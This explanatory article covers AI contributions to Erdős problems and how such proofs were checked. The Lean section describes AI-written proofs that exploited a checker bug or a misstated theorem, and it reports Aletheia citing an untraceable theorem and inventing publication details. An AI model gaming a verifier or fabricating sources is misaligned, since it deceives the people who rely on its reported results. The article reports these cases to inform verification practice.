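In *Local Bernstein theory, and lower bounds for Lebesgue constants*, Tao (2026) studied interpolation, which is fitting a curve through known points to estimate the values in between. For example, if you measure the temperature at positions −1, 0 and 1, exactly one curve of the form ax² + bx + c passes through the three readings. The curve's height at position ½ is −0.125 times the first reading, plus 0.75 times the second, plus 0.375 times the third.

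If each reading could be wrong by one degree in either direction, the estimate could be off by as much as 0.125 + 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.25 degrees, which happens when all three errors push it the same way. This worst-case magnification is the value of the Lebesgue function at that position, and the function's largest value on an interval is the Lebesgue constant. For these three points, the constant on the interval from −1 to 1 is also 1.25.

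With more points, equal spacing makes the constant grow exponentially, while the best arrangements keep it to about (2/π) log n + 0.52 for n points. That is roughly 2.4 for 20 points and 9.3 for a million. Erdős had proved that no arrangement can bring the constant more than a fixed amount below (2/π) log n.

He and Turán then asked whether you could place the points so that errors stay unusually small on a shorter interval, such as 0 to 0.1, if you allow larger errors elsewhere. Erdős and József Szabados showed that the constant on a shorter interval must still grow in proportion to log n, but they couldn't show that the factor has to be 2/π. Erdős had once announced the 2/π result, but in 1993 he wrote that "we are very far from being able to prove this", so his earlier proof was apparently incomplete.

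Tao found the question on Bloom's site, where it is Problem 1153. He proved that, however the points are placed, the constant on any fixed interval is at least (2/π) log n minus an amount that depends only on the interval. He also proved that the average of the Lebesgue function over the interval is at least about (4/π²) log n. So the magnification must reach about 0.64 log n somewhere in the interval and average at least about 0.41 log n.

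The theorem also comes close to settling Problem 1132, which is whether there are positions where the magnification is at least (2/π) log n minus a constant for infinitely many n. Tao could prove this only with the constant replaced by a term that grows with n, though the term can grow as slowly as you like. He doubts that his method alone can reduce the term to a constant.

### Who found which part of the proof

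Tao's post on his blog, What's new, has the same title as the paper and describes how he reached the two results. AI mattered much more for the result about the average than for the one about the maximum, and Problem 1153 is about the maximum.

For both, he began with a simpler "toy" problem about sums of sine and cosine waves. The fastest wave in each sum completes n cycles as x goes from 0 to 2π, and the sum crosses zero 2n times in that range. By a classical inequality of Sergei Bernstein, if such a sum never exceeds a height A, its slope never exceeds nA. Dividing the sum's greatest height by its slope at each zero, ignoring signs, therefore gives 2n numbers that are each at least 1/n. These add up to at least 2, which solves the toy version for the maximum.

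The curves in interpolation are polynomials, which eventually grow without limit, so Bernstein's inequality doesn't apply to them directly. Tao proved a local version for functions that behave like waves only within a certain region. This gave him a weaker form of the answer to Problem 1153, in a draft he developed through conversations with Sothanaphan and Aron Bhalla. He reached the final form by combining it with ideas from Erdős's older work. Sothanaphan used GPT in this half to supply a rigorous version of one claim, which Tao included in the paper and credited to him.

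The average took longer. Its toy version multiplies the total area between the combined wave and the horizontal axis, over the full range, by the sum of 1/|slope| over all the zeros. Tao wanted to show that this product is always at least 8.

For cos x, the area is 4. The slopes at the two zeros are −1 and 1, so the reciprocals of their absolute values add up to 2, and the product is 4 × 2 = 8. Raising the wave by half a unit, to cos x + ½, increases the area to about 4.51 and the sum to about 2.31, which gives a product of about 10.4.

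AlphaEvolve's numerical search supported the bound of 8 and suggested that only plain waves reach it, but it gave no direct clue to a proof. The paper says these experiments led Tao to the idea of bounding the two quantities separately. According to the blog post, he realised himself that the expression was a product. He then calculated that small changes to a plain wave can't reduce the area if they leave the wave's fastest part unchanged. From this he guessed that the area is always at least 4 times the height of the fastest part. AlphaEvolve's numerical results supported the guess, but he couldn't see how to prove it, so he decided to try ChatGPT Pro.

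ChatGPT recognised a standard type of approximation problem and gave a proof. The proof uses a square wave, which equals 1 wherever the fastest part is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. Multiplying the combined wave by this square wave flips some pieces across the axis without changing their size, so the area above the axis minus the area below it can't exceed the original total area.

A square wave is a sum of waves with frequencies n, 3n, 5n and so on. Multiplying two waves of different frequencies and integrating over the full range gives zero. The combined wave contains no frequency above n, so multiplying it by the square wave and integrating leaves only its fastest part, which contributes exactly 4 times its height. For cos x + ½, the ½ counts positively over half the range and negatively over the other half, so it cancels. The cosine contributes 4, which is less than the true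 area of 4.51.

This method didn't seem to work for the sum over the zeros, so Tao switched to pen and paper. He noticed that the sum looked almost like a sum of residues, which are numbers that describe how a function behaves near a point where it becomes infinite. A classical theorem turns such a sum into an integral along a path around the points. Tao moved the path far from the zeros, to a region of the complex plane where the fastest part of the wave is much larger than everything else and the integral is easy to calculate. He found that the sum is at least 2 divided by the height of the fastest part. Multiplying the two bounds cancels the height and leaves 8.

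After further discussion with ChatGPT, Tao adapted its argument to a wider class of functions. He then got from waves back to polynomials himself. He thought AI could quite possibly have helped with these later steps too, but he didn't need it.

The paper lists several other uses of AI. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude found many of the references and suggested ideas for proving a supporting lemma. Tao, Sothanaphan and Bhalla each used GPT to find errors in an earlier version. Gemini drew most of the plots, and other tools completed phrases and did routine typesetting. Tao wrote the rest of the text himself.

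It is fair to credit Tao with solving Problem 1153 and ChatGPT with proving one lemma for a companion result. The lemma was a real contribution, because Tao had tried to prove it and hadn't seen how. But he had also reduced the problem to a short, precise inequality and had numerical evidence that it was true. Gemini played a similar role in Problem 367, though van Doorn had supplied the statement to prove. On Tao's January spectrum, the paper falls somewhere between a close collaboration and traditional research with AI in a supporting role.

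### Referee and commentator

As early as November 2014, Tao predicted that hundreds of people might one day work on a project together and that computers might check the results. He was speaking on a panel of prize-winning mathematicians, and the other panellists were incredulous, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026). Bloom's comment threads were a small version of what he had in mind, and he became one of their most active contributors. When he was ten, Tao had also met Erdős.

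He often acted as an unpaid referee on the site. He questioned van Doorn's argument on Problem 1102, checked Somani's proof of Problem 281 and read the ten reruns of Problem 1196. He also helped solve Problems 367 and 1026. On 12 February, shortly before First Proof ended, he pointed people to the site's advice for anyone who thinks an AI has solved an open problem, and added warnings about proofs in Lean.

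Journalists also turned to him to explain what the results meant. Scientific American called him a "prominent scorekeeper" in April. His first impressions therefore carried a lot of weight, and he sometimes had to revise them. KoishiChan's literature search overturned his early verdict on Problem 281, which The Decoder had quoted. He first thought the AI had been lucky with Problem 1196, but changed his mind after reading the reruns. He posted these corrections publicly, on the wiki or in the problem's thread, but people who had read only the news stories were unlikely to see them.

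Some of his posts discussed AI's effect on research more generally. On 23 February, Tao argued that counting new ideas isn't enough, because bad ones waste time. He proposed a deliberately crude model in which progress depends on the number of good new ideas multiplied by the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole pool of ideas.

For example, suppose a field has 10 good ideas among 100, and AI raises this to 30 good ideas among 1,000. With the share of good ideas as the ratio, the product falls from 10 × 0.1 = 1 to 30 × 0.03 = 0.9. The field has three times as many good ideas but is slightly worse off, because people have to sort through so many bad ones. Bloom described the same problem when he complained about long AI-written papers that nobody has read.

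### Were the solutions "cheap wins"?

Tao called AI's successes "cheap wins" in an interview with The Atlantic in February 2026. He explained why in more detail that spring to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Tao said that almost all of the 50 or so problems AI had helped solve had basically no literature. Erdős had mentioned them once or twice, and perhaps a few people had casually tried them. He said the typical solution combined an obscure technique with some other known result.

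Tao compared the problems to walls of different heights in the dark, and the AI tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person. He thought the tools had already found the easier problems. He knew of three separate attempts to run leading models on every problem on the list, and none had produced another purely AI solution. He said a few more problems might be solved after the next big advance in the models.

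This describes the results up to February well. It is consistent with the experts' modest opinion of Aletheia's four new solutions and with Pomerance's quick route to Problem 728.

It soon stopped being a good guide to what AI could do. In April, GPT-5.4 Pro solved Problem 1196, which specialists had failed to solve and which already had a literature. Tao told Scientific American that the problem was "maybe easier than expected", and that people had had "some kind of mental block". It could therefore still count as a low wall that experts had mistaken for a high one. The solution also matched Tao's comment to Patel that an AI might occasionally get lucky with a prestigious problem by finding a shortcut everyone else had missed.

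Quanta Magazine reported that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman called OpenAI's counterexample for the unit distance problem "an intimidating construction", and that other people used related techniques to solve further important problems within days. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten more advances by its model Astra, including solutions to three Erdős problems.

Later results went far beyond Bloom's list, to problems that had already received much attention. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses OpenAI's AI-generated solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, announced on 8 September. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of the primes, is another. AIAIAI.FYI's news summary page, *Math*, lists a Lean proof of it by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician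 at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude.

Tao also told The Atlantic that he would rather have a conversation with an AI than use a push-button system. He explained to Patel's audience that two people working on a problem test an idea, see where it fails and modify it, so even a failed attempt gives them something to build on. The models mostly succeeded or failed outright, and each new session started with no memory of the last one. When the standard techniques had run out, he found that following a model's suggestions often wasted more time than it saved.

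Tao's own paper is an example of what he meant. AlphaEvolve tested each guess, ChatGPT proved one of them, and he used what he had learned to choose the next step. But Price got the proof of Problem 1196 by typing in the question and waiting, which is close to pushing a button, and the conversation came after the conjecture was settled.

Tao told Patel that the kind of paper he now writes would take five times as long without AI, but that without it he would leave out many of the plots, the numerical work and the deeper literature searches. A paper like those he wrote in 2020 would take nearly as long as before even with AI, he said, because he still solved the hardest part with pen and paper. The March paper mostly fits this account, though ChatGPT's lemma is a partial exception.

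### Stepping back

By August 2026, Tao had left the Erdős problem community "to focus on getting work done", as Quanta Magazine put it. The wiki he had started stopped receiving updates around the end of June, though Quanta doesn't connect this to his departure. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying them because he sees no point now that AI can solve them.

On 12 September, four days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao also published an essay by De Toffoli and Duede on his blog. The essay is about whether AI will leave mathematics "solved", as many people say chess and Go are.

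## What was left for people to do when a laboratory ran the search?

Price and Barreto tried Erdős problems in small batches. In one week in December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. Nobody had to guess which problems were easy or guide the model through each one, but people still had to read the answers, which was slow.

### From 700 problems to 13 useful answers

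Aletheia's built-in verifier rejected the answers to 488 problems and passed 212. Feng and colleagues report what happened next:

| Stage | Who did it | Answers left |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting every problem marked open | Aletheia | 700 |
| Removing answers that looked wrong | Aletheia's verifier | 212 |
| Removing ambiguous cases | Mathematicians | 200 |
| Removing wrong proofs | Mathematicians | 63 |
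| Removing correct answers to the wrong question | Mathematicians, with outside experts | 13 |
| Removing results already in the literature | Mathematicians, with outside experts and finally van Doorn | 4 |

The verifier rejected 488 of the 700 answers, which saved people a lot of reading. Of the answers that remained, people could clearly grade 200, and 137 of those had fundamental errors, so wrong proofs still outnumbered right ones by more than two to one. The team didn't have enough people to grade all 700, so nobody knows how many of the rejected proofs were correct.

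Another 50 answers were correct but pointless. They settled a reading of the problem that Erdős can't have meant, and often a trivial one.

People graded the answers in two rounds. Most graders in the first round weren't experts in the relevant field, and they worked quickly, accepting that they would make some mistakes. They left 27 candidates for a smaller group of specialists, who asked outside experts for help when a proof was right but might not be new. Since 63 answers were technically correct, the first round must have set aside at least 36 correct ones, presumably because they answered the wrong question.

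Feng and colleagues don't say how many hours this took. They credit 18 of the paper's 24 authors with mathematical contributions, including Barreto, who by then was working with the laboratory as well as posting on Bloom's site. About seven weeks passed between the end of Aletheia's run and the first version of the paper on 29 January, though the team spent some of that time writing.

Much of the trouble in the last stages came from definitions. Nobody had given Aletheia the conventions listed on Bloom's site, so it often interpreted technical terms in a valid but different sense. Including those conventions in the prompts might have saved the experts a lot of work.

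Problem 75 shows how late a flaw in a problem's statement could turn up. It asks for an infinite graph that needs uncountably many colours, but whose finite parts all contain large sets of points with no links between them. Aletheia correctly derived an answer from a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson. The team learned only after consulting outside experts that the statement lacked a condition on how many points the graph may have. Bloom had copied the statement accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had left the condition out.

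### What was in the final 13

Aletheia solved five of the 13 problems by finding a published solution. One was Problem 333, the subject of Barreto's mistaken Christmas announcement. KoishiChan posted the correction on Bloom's site, and Feng and colleagues credit it to their team because Aletheia had already found the 1977 paper. The correction therefore came from an AI literature search, though it had looked like one reader's recollection.

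For four more problems, Aletheia produced its own solution, but people later found an earlier one. That left four apparently new results: full solutions to Problems 652 and 1051, and partial solutions to Problems 654 and 1040.

The first version of the paper counted five new results and eight old ones. The count changed on 5 February because van Doorn noticed that the part of Problem 935 Aletheia had solved was almost identical to a question in Problem 367. Aletheia had also used the same construction he had posted in a comment on 20 November. The team checked its logs and found that Aletheia hadn't opened the page with his comment, which was too recent to be in the model's training data. The total stayed at 13. Jiang and colleagues still give the older split, while Liu counts four new solutions.

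Several of the 13 answers contained mistakes that people had to repair or cut:

- For Problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem that the team couldn't find, with the wrong exponents. A similar theorem in another paper by the same mathematicians made the argument work.
- For Problem 1040, it answered the first of two questions correctly but misapplied a published result to the second.
- For Problem 1105, it invented publication details for a paper that nobody had published.

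Problem 654 shows why a solution might count as only partial. Erdős asked whether n points in a plane, with no four on a circle, must include one that has almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on each of two perpendicular axes, in matching pairs on either side of the centre. The two points in each pair are equally far from any point on the other axis, so no point has more than about three-quarters of n different distances. This answers the question on Bloom's site. But elsewhere Erdős had also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules out this arrangement. Aletheia identified the extra condition and tried that version too, but its solution was wrong.

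The search produced four new results, or 0.6 percent of the 700 problems, and two of them are partial. A success rate of 13 in 700, or 1.9 percent, would be misleading because nine of the 13 problems already had solutions. On Tao's advice, the team reported the failures along with the successes.

### Problem 1051, and what people added to it

Problem 1051, the most interesting of the four, concerns the infinite sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + …, where a₁ < a₂ < a₃ < … are positive whole numbers. If the numbers grow slowly, the sum can be rational, meaning that it equals a fraction p/q of whole numbers. For 1, 2, 3, 4, …, it is 1. In 1980 Erdős and Graham asked whether the sum is always irrational if aₙ eventually stays above c^(2ⁿ) for some c > 1. In a sequence that grows at this rate, such as 4, 16, 256, 65,536, …, the number of digits roughly doubles with each term.

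Aletheia began with a classical idea. If the total is a fraction p/q, then multiplying the part of the sum from 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁) onwards by q and by a₁a₂…aₙ gives a whole number, because the same multiplication turns p/q and all the earlier terms into whole numbers. The result is also positive, so it is at least 1.

For the sequence 4, 16, 256, 65,536, …, when n = 3, the product is 2¹⁴ and the rest of the sum is about 1/2²⁴, so q would have to be at least about 1,000. When n = 4, the minimum is about 260,000. It keeps rising as n grows, so no fixed q can work.

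Other sequences are harder because the problem sets only a minimum rate of growth. A sequence could grow much faster at some points, which might make the product too large for the argument. Aletheia derived a maximum from the assumption that the total is p/q, which implies that each later term is at most 1.5q times the product of all the terms before it.

This forces aₙ to behave like L^(2ⁿ) in the long run, for some fixed L > 1. The product of the first n terms then behaves like L^(2 × 2ⁿ), while the rest of the sum is only about 1/L^(3 × 2ⁿ). The product of these two quantities and q shrinks to zero, but it has to be at least 1, so the total is irrational.

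Feng and colleagues found only a minor slip in the raw proof, and tentatively called the result an early example of an AI system solving a "slightly non-trivial" open Erdős problem by itself. Barreto later formalised the proof in Lean.

Barreto, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Irrationality of rapidly converging series*, then generalised the result. They describe who did each step:

1. Aletheia's proof used some rough estimates, such as replacing 1.7 with 2, which suggested to the human authors that a stronger result was possible.
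2. The authors proved that slower growth is enough, and extended the result to products of any fixed number of consecutive terms.
3. Gemini Deep Think proposed a further generalisation, in which each factor can have its own exponent, and proved it together with Aletheia.
4. The authors found counterexamples showing that the growth rate in step 2 is the best possible.
5. Using ideas from an old paper by Erdős, the authors weakened the conditions of Deep Think's theorem. They also found more general counterexamples.

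For the original sum, the new rate replaces the 2 in c^(2ⁿ) with the golden ratio, about 1.618. The number of digits then has to grow by about 62 percent with each term instead of doubling.

The reason is a comparison like the one in Aletheia's proof. Suppose each term has r times as many digits as the one before. The product of the first n terms then has about r/(r − 1) times as many digits as aₙ, and aₙaₙ₊₁ has about 1 + r times as many. For r = 2, these factors are 2 and 3. The argument works as long as the second factor is larger, and the two are equal when r² = r + 1, which makes r the golden ratio. The authors found sequences that grow at exactly this rate and whose total is an ordinary fraction.

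Deep Think's version leaves more unresolved. For the sum of 1/(aₙ × aₙ₊₂² × aₙ₊₃), for example, the theorem requires a rate of about 1.914, while the counterexamples reach only 1.345.

People and AI both contributed to the mathematics. Aletheia picked the problem out of 700 and found the first proof. People noticed that it could be stronger, and a model then formulated a theorem that they hadn't. Barreto and colleagues stress that each step depended on the ones before it, and that people did all the writing.

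### Preparing the statements first

DeepMind's team could have used Lean to filter Aletheia's answers. Barreto wrote in Asher's *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (2026), an online discussion among Lean users, that he had pushed for software to translate the answers into Lean. The team turned him down because people would have had to check that the statements were right. Another participant, Joseph Myers, pointed out that Lean could have helped separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but not decide which correct ones were interesting.

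In May 2026, DeepMind reported on another of its systems. This one started from statements that volunteers and others had already written in Lean, so people did much of their work before the search. Lean rejected the wrong proofs.

The system's score of 9 out of 353 counts Lean statements rather than Erdős problems, and some statements are parts or variants of the same problem. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine belong to seven problems, and the system clearly solved four of them (26, 125, 152 and 846). Bloom's site also marks Problem 741 as solved, but the answer depends on what "density" means. The system disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another, and a third is still open. It settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138.

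If every attempt cost $300, in line with Quanta Magazine's estimate, the 353 attempts cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement settled. People no longer had to read hundreds of faulty proofs, but they still had to write the statements and work out which problems the nine results had actually solved.

### The unit distance problem

OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture came out the same month, on 20 May, and left people with a very different job. It was a single result of obvious importance, and the hard part was understanding it.

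On an ordinary square grid of n points, each point has four neighbours at distance 1, so about 2n pairs are one unit apart. You can get more pairs by shrinking the grid so that a distance of 5 becomes the unit. Each point then has 12 partners, because you can go five steps along an axis or three steps one way and four the other, which gives about 6n pairs. Larger grids allow distances with more partners, but the total grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős expected that no arrangement could do much better.

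OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning model found an infinite family of arrangements with more pairs than the grids. The number of pairs grows like n raised to a fixed power greater than 1, so the advantage keeps increasing.

OpenAI's model found the counterexample, but well-known experts checked the argument and made it readable. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) reports that mathematicians including Noga Alon, Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted a companion paper on the day of OpenAI's announcement, so they must have started before it. They described the paper as a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the proof, and included their reflections.

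### A test with no human guidance

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that laboratories rarely disclose their failures, their costs or how much people guided the models. The study of 700 problems had reported its failures, but not its costs or hours of human work. On 1 September, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test meant to make benchmarking on Erdős problems more rigorous.

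Each of the five models had one attempt at each of Bloom's 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The models could run code, use Lean and consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier, but they had no internet access. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human hints.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. At $300 an attempt, that is about $10,000 per solution. The other four models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 from Anthropic, solved none. Astra also disproved Problem 1 in a run where Epoch AI initially tracked its spending using another model's lower prices, so the run was allowed to spend more than intended. The disproof cost $405 at Astra's real prices, and Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it because it exceeded the limit.

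They also made many extra attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different settings. These don't count towards the score, but they brought the number of solutions to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
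| 126: primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs with many links | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: growth rates in extremal graph theory | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The table includes the benchmark run. Problems 74 and 126 were evidently well within Astra's reach, since it solved them every time. The six disproofs of Problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and so do the four proofs of Problem 126. Spending more didn't help with most of the other problems. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or over $44,000 for each of the five problems solved.

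In the test, people no longer choose which successes to announce, steer the model towards an idea or read hundreds of faulty proofs. Searching for an earlier solution is also easier, because Bloom chose well-studied problems that he knew to be open.

Bloom still had to choose the problems and settle what they meant. Where Erdős had left several possible questions, Bloom picked the one that best captured the spirit of the problem. Most of the Lean statements already existed, but software translated 18, and he checked each one.

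People also have to make sense of the proofs. Problem 1, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The powers of two work, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like if n is large enough.

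Astra's argument used matrices. While trying to understand it, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which he found more natural. He also noticed that the proof doesn't give a value for how large n has to be, though a little more work could probably fix this. Reading the argument for Problem 74 showed that it apparently gives a specific numerical bound, although the Lean theorem establishes only that some bound exists. Bloom posted informal explanations on his site, which he and Adamczewski describe as placeholders until experts write proper papers.

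### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted about 234 of the 372 (63 percent) as fully solved. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

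The release included many Erdős problems, and Epoch AI credits it with many of the 17 solutions listed for Bloom's test by 29 October. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard before the test.

People couldn't keep up with the results as they had in January, when DeepMind's mathematicians needed weeks to narrow 212 answers to 13. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof, so people didn't need to check those arguments line by line. But four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders couldn't tell how much guidance the model had received on the rest.

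## How were the proofs checked?

On 30 November 2025, Anh Nguyễn told other Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that Aristotle had proved Problem 124 "all by itself". Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, replied that "before everyone goes crazy", someone who knew the Erdős problems had to confirm that the Lean statement was the right one, and someone had to check that the literature didn't already contain a solution.

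Checking an AI proof meant asking whether the argument was valid, whether it settled the problem Erdős meant, and whether it was new. A reader, a second model or Lean could check the argument. Deciding whether it settled the intended problem required people who knew Erdős's work. To find out whether the proof was new, people searched old papers, often with AI tools, but they could rarely be certain.

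### Readers and second models

Proofs in ordinary prose relied mainly on readers in the comment threads to check them. Tao, for example, checked the argument for Problem 281. A good reader can also explain how an argument works, but needs time and the right background.

The second round of First Proof gives an idea of how much work it takes to check proofs thoroughly. Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty expert referees graded 39 AI submissions to ten problems, with two or three referees per submission. That makes between 78 and 117 reviews. The referees considered novelty, exposition and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions instead of rejecting a flawed proof. The organisers would need a similar effort to grade any new system.

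Checking a proof with a second model costs far less but is also less reliable. Aletheia's verifier passed more wrong proofs than right ones in December 2025, and Claude Opus judged two proofs of Problem 281 equivalent but failed to detect an error in one of them. Criticism by a model was most useful for discarding bad answers before a person looked at the rest.

### What a Lean check guarantees

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and the libraries it uses. This holds however long the proof is, and whoever or whatever wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four levels of checking, each stricter than the last:

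| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue double tick in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem, though results it relies on may be unfinished |
| List of axioms | Reveals unfinished steps and extra assumptions anywhere in the proof |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches code that bypassed it the first time |
| Comparator | Builds the proof in an isolated environment and compares its statement with a trusted copy |

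The manual calls a proof "honest" if its author is trying to produce a valid one, and "malicious" if it may have been written to mislead the user. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. A model trained to get its output past Lean can learn ways to trick the checker as well as learning mathematics.

Jason Rute, a former mathematician, started a discussion called *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), in which Niels Voss listed several ways people had already fooled Lean. In April 2025, for example, a reader noticed that some published proofs by DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model that writes Lean, depended on a bug. An old version of Lean could silently treat the goal as finished if a certain search command failed. Listing the proofs' axioms would have revealed the gap. Rute thought such cases had been rare so far.

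Even with Comparator, readers still have to trust a few things, including Lean's logic and the program that implements it. Epoch AI says Lean surely has bugs, but expects them to let a false proof through only very rarely. Two other gaps matter more in practice.

### Extra axioms and wrong statements

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, which are harmless, but a user can add more. If you add the twin prime conjecture as an axiom, Lean will accept a one-line proof of it. A user can also write `sorry` in place of an unfinished proof, and Lean will treat the missing part as an axiom.

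Someone might add an extra axiom for an honest reason, such as assuming a published theorem because formalizing it would take months. Rute didn't want to rule this out, but thought that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

A wrong statement is harder to catch, because no command can list the ways in which a formula differs from what its writer meant. Suppose someone wants to state the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, like 11 and 13. They might write this:

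```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
    p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p - q ≤ 2
```

In words, for every N there are primes p and q, both larger than N, whose difference is at most 2. But the statement doesn't require p and q to be different. Since there are infinitely many primes, you can pick one above N and use it for both, which makes the difference 0.

Adding the condition that p and q are different doesn't repair the statement. In Lean, subtracting a whole number of this type from a smaller one gives 0, so 7 − 11 is 0. Any two different primes above N therefore meet the conditions if p is the smaller one. Lean would accept either proof without extra axioms, but neither would make progress on the twin prime conjecture. Replacing the last condition with p = q + 2 fixes both problems.

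The Lean version of Problem 480 had this kind of flaw, an "m" in place of an "n". The mathematical physicist John Baez says the tool that exploited it was Aristotle.

Comparator can stop a submission from replacing the statement with an easier one, but someone has to get the trusted copy of the statement right, so Alexeev typed the final statement for Problem 367 himself. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, includes whether the statement is correct, and how anyone knows, among the questions that remain after the usual Lean checks.

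Lean statements of famous conjectures are easier to check, because many people can examine one shared version. Timothy Chow, another participant in the December discussion, pointed out that a typical referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches some lemma in a new paper. Even a well-known problem may be translated incorrectly. Epoch AI said that the 18 statements software had translated for its test had passed an initial review, but that its staff weren't Lean experts and errors might remain, so it was looking for specialists to check them.

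### What did Erdős mean?

A Lean statement can match the wording of a problem and still not capture the question Erdős meant to ask, because he sometimes wrote down something different from what he intended. This may have happened with Problem 124, which is about adding powers of different numbers.

One example of the problem uses the bases 3, 4 and 7, whose powers are 1, 3, 9, 27, … and 1, 4, 16, 64, … and 1, 7, 49, 343, …. The question is whether you can make every large enough whole number by adding some of these powers, using each at most once. In the version that Aristotle solved, the bases can be any distinct whole numbers d, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to 1 or more. For 3, 4 and 7, the total is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

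The answer is yes, and a proof takes only a few lines. In order, the powers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. Sums of the 1s give every number up to 3. Adding the 3 extends this to 6, and adding the 4 extends it to 10. No gap appears as long as each new power is at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier ones.

To see that this always holds, let x be the next power. For each base d, the powers of d below x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) total at least 1.

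The harder version removes the smallest powers, such as the 1s, and requires that the bases have no common factor. The sums then have gaps at the start, so the simple argument no longer works. For example, you can't make 5 from the powers 3, 4, 7, 9, …. This version comes from a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. The easier one appeared in two fairly obscure problem collections that Erdős published in 1997.

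Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had correctly solved the problem as Erdős stated it in at least one source. But he suggested that Erdős might have known the easy solution, meant to ask the harder question and written it down wrongly, though he called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

Lean couldn't have settled which version Erdős meant, since both are well-formed statements. Bloom had to compare what Erdős wrote in several places with what Erdős would probably have noticed. That comparison can justify listing the two versions separately, but it can't establish what Erdős was thinking.

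### Was the result new?

A literature search can't prove that a result is new, because it may have missed the right paper. After Barreto's mistake over Problem 333, KoishiChan and other regulars searched for earlier solutions to problems that AI had apparently solved. They found none for Problem 728 but found one for Problem 281. An AI proof for Problem 897 also turned out to match an older one. In January 2026 Tao wrote that in most of the cases before 728, someone had later found a solution in the literature.

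Bloom said he wouldn't be surprised if Problem 124 had appeared in a mathematical competition, perhaps set by someone who didn't know of its connection with Erdős. If so, the solution could have been in Aristotle's training data even though no research paper contained it.

Even when an older proof turns up, it is hard to tell whether the model had learned it. TongKe Xue, one of the Lean users discussing Problem 124, asked if anyone could measure how close the AI proof was to the most similar proof in the training data. The laboratories keep that data private, so outsiders can't check. A log can record which pages a system opened during a run, as Aletheia's logs did, but not what it learned in training.

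GPT-5.2 Pro's argument for Problem 281 was quite different from the older proof, which makes copying less likely. But a close match, as in Problem 897, doesn't prove that a model copied, because an easy problem may have only one natural solution.

Copying is also a matter of degree. Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by Tao, describe a range from reproducing a published solution to combining known techniques in ways that would count as proper research. If a problem is known to be open, there is no complete solution to reproduce. But its proof may still not contain a new idea, because even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to an existing method that everyone had missed. Experts may need a long time to tell whether a proof contains a new idea or only such a change.

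### Advice for people with an AI proof

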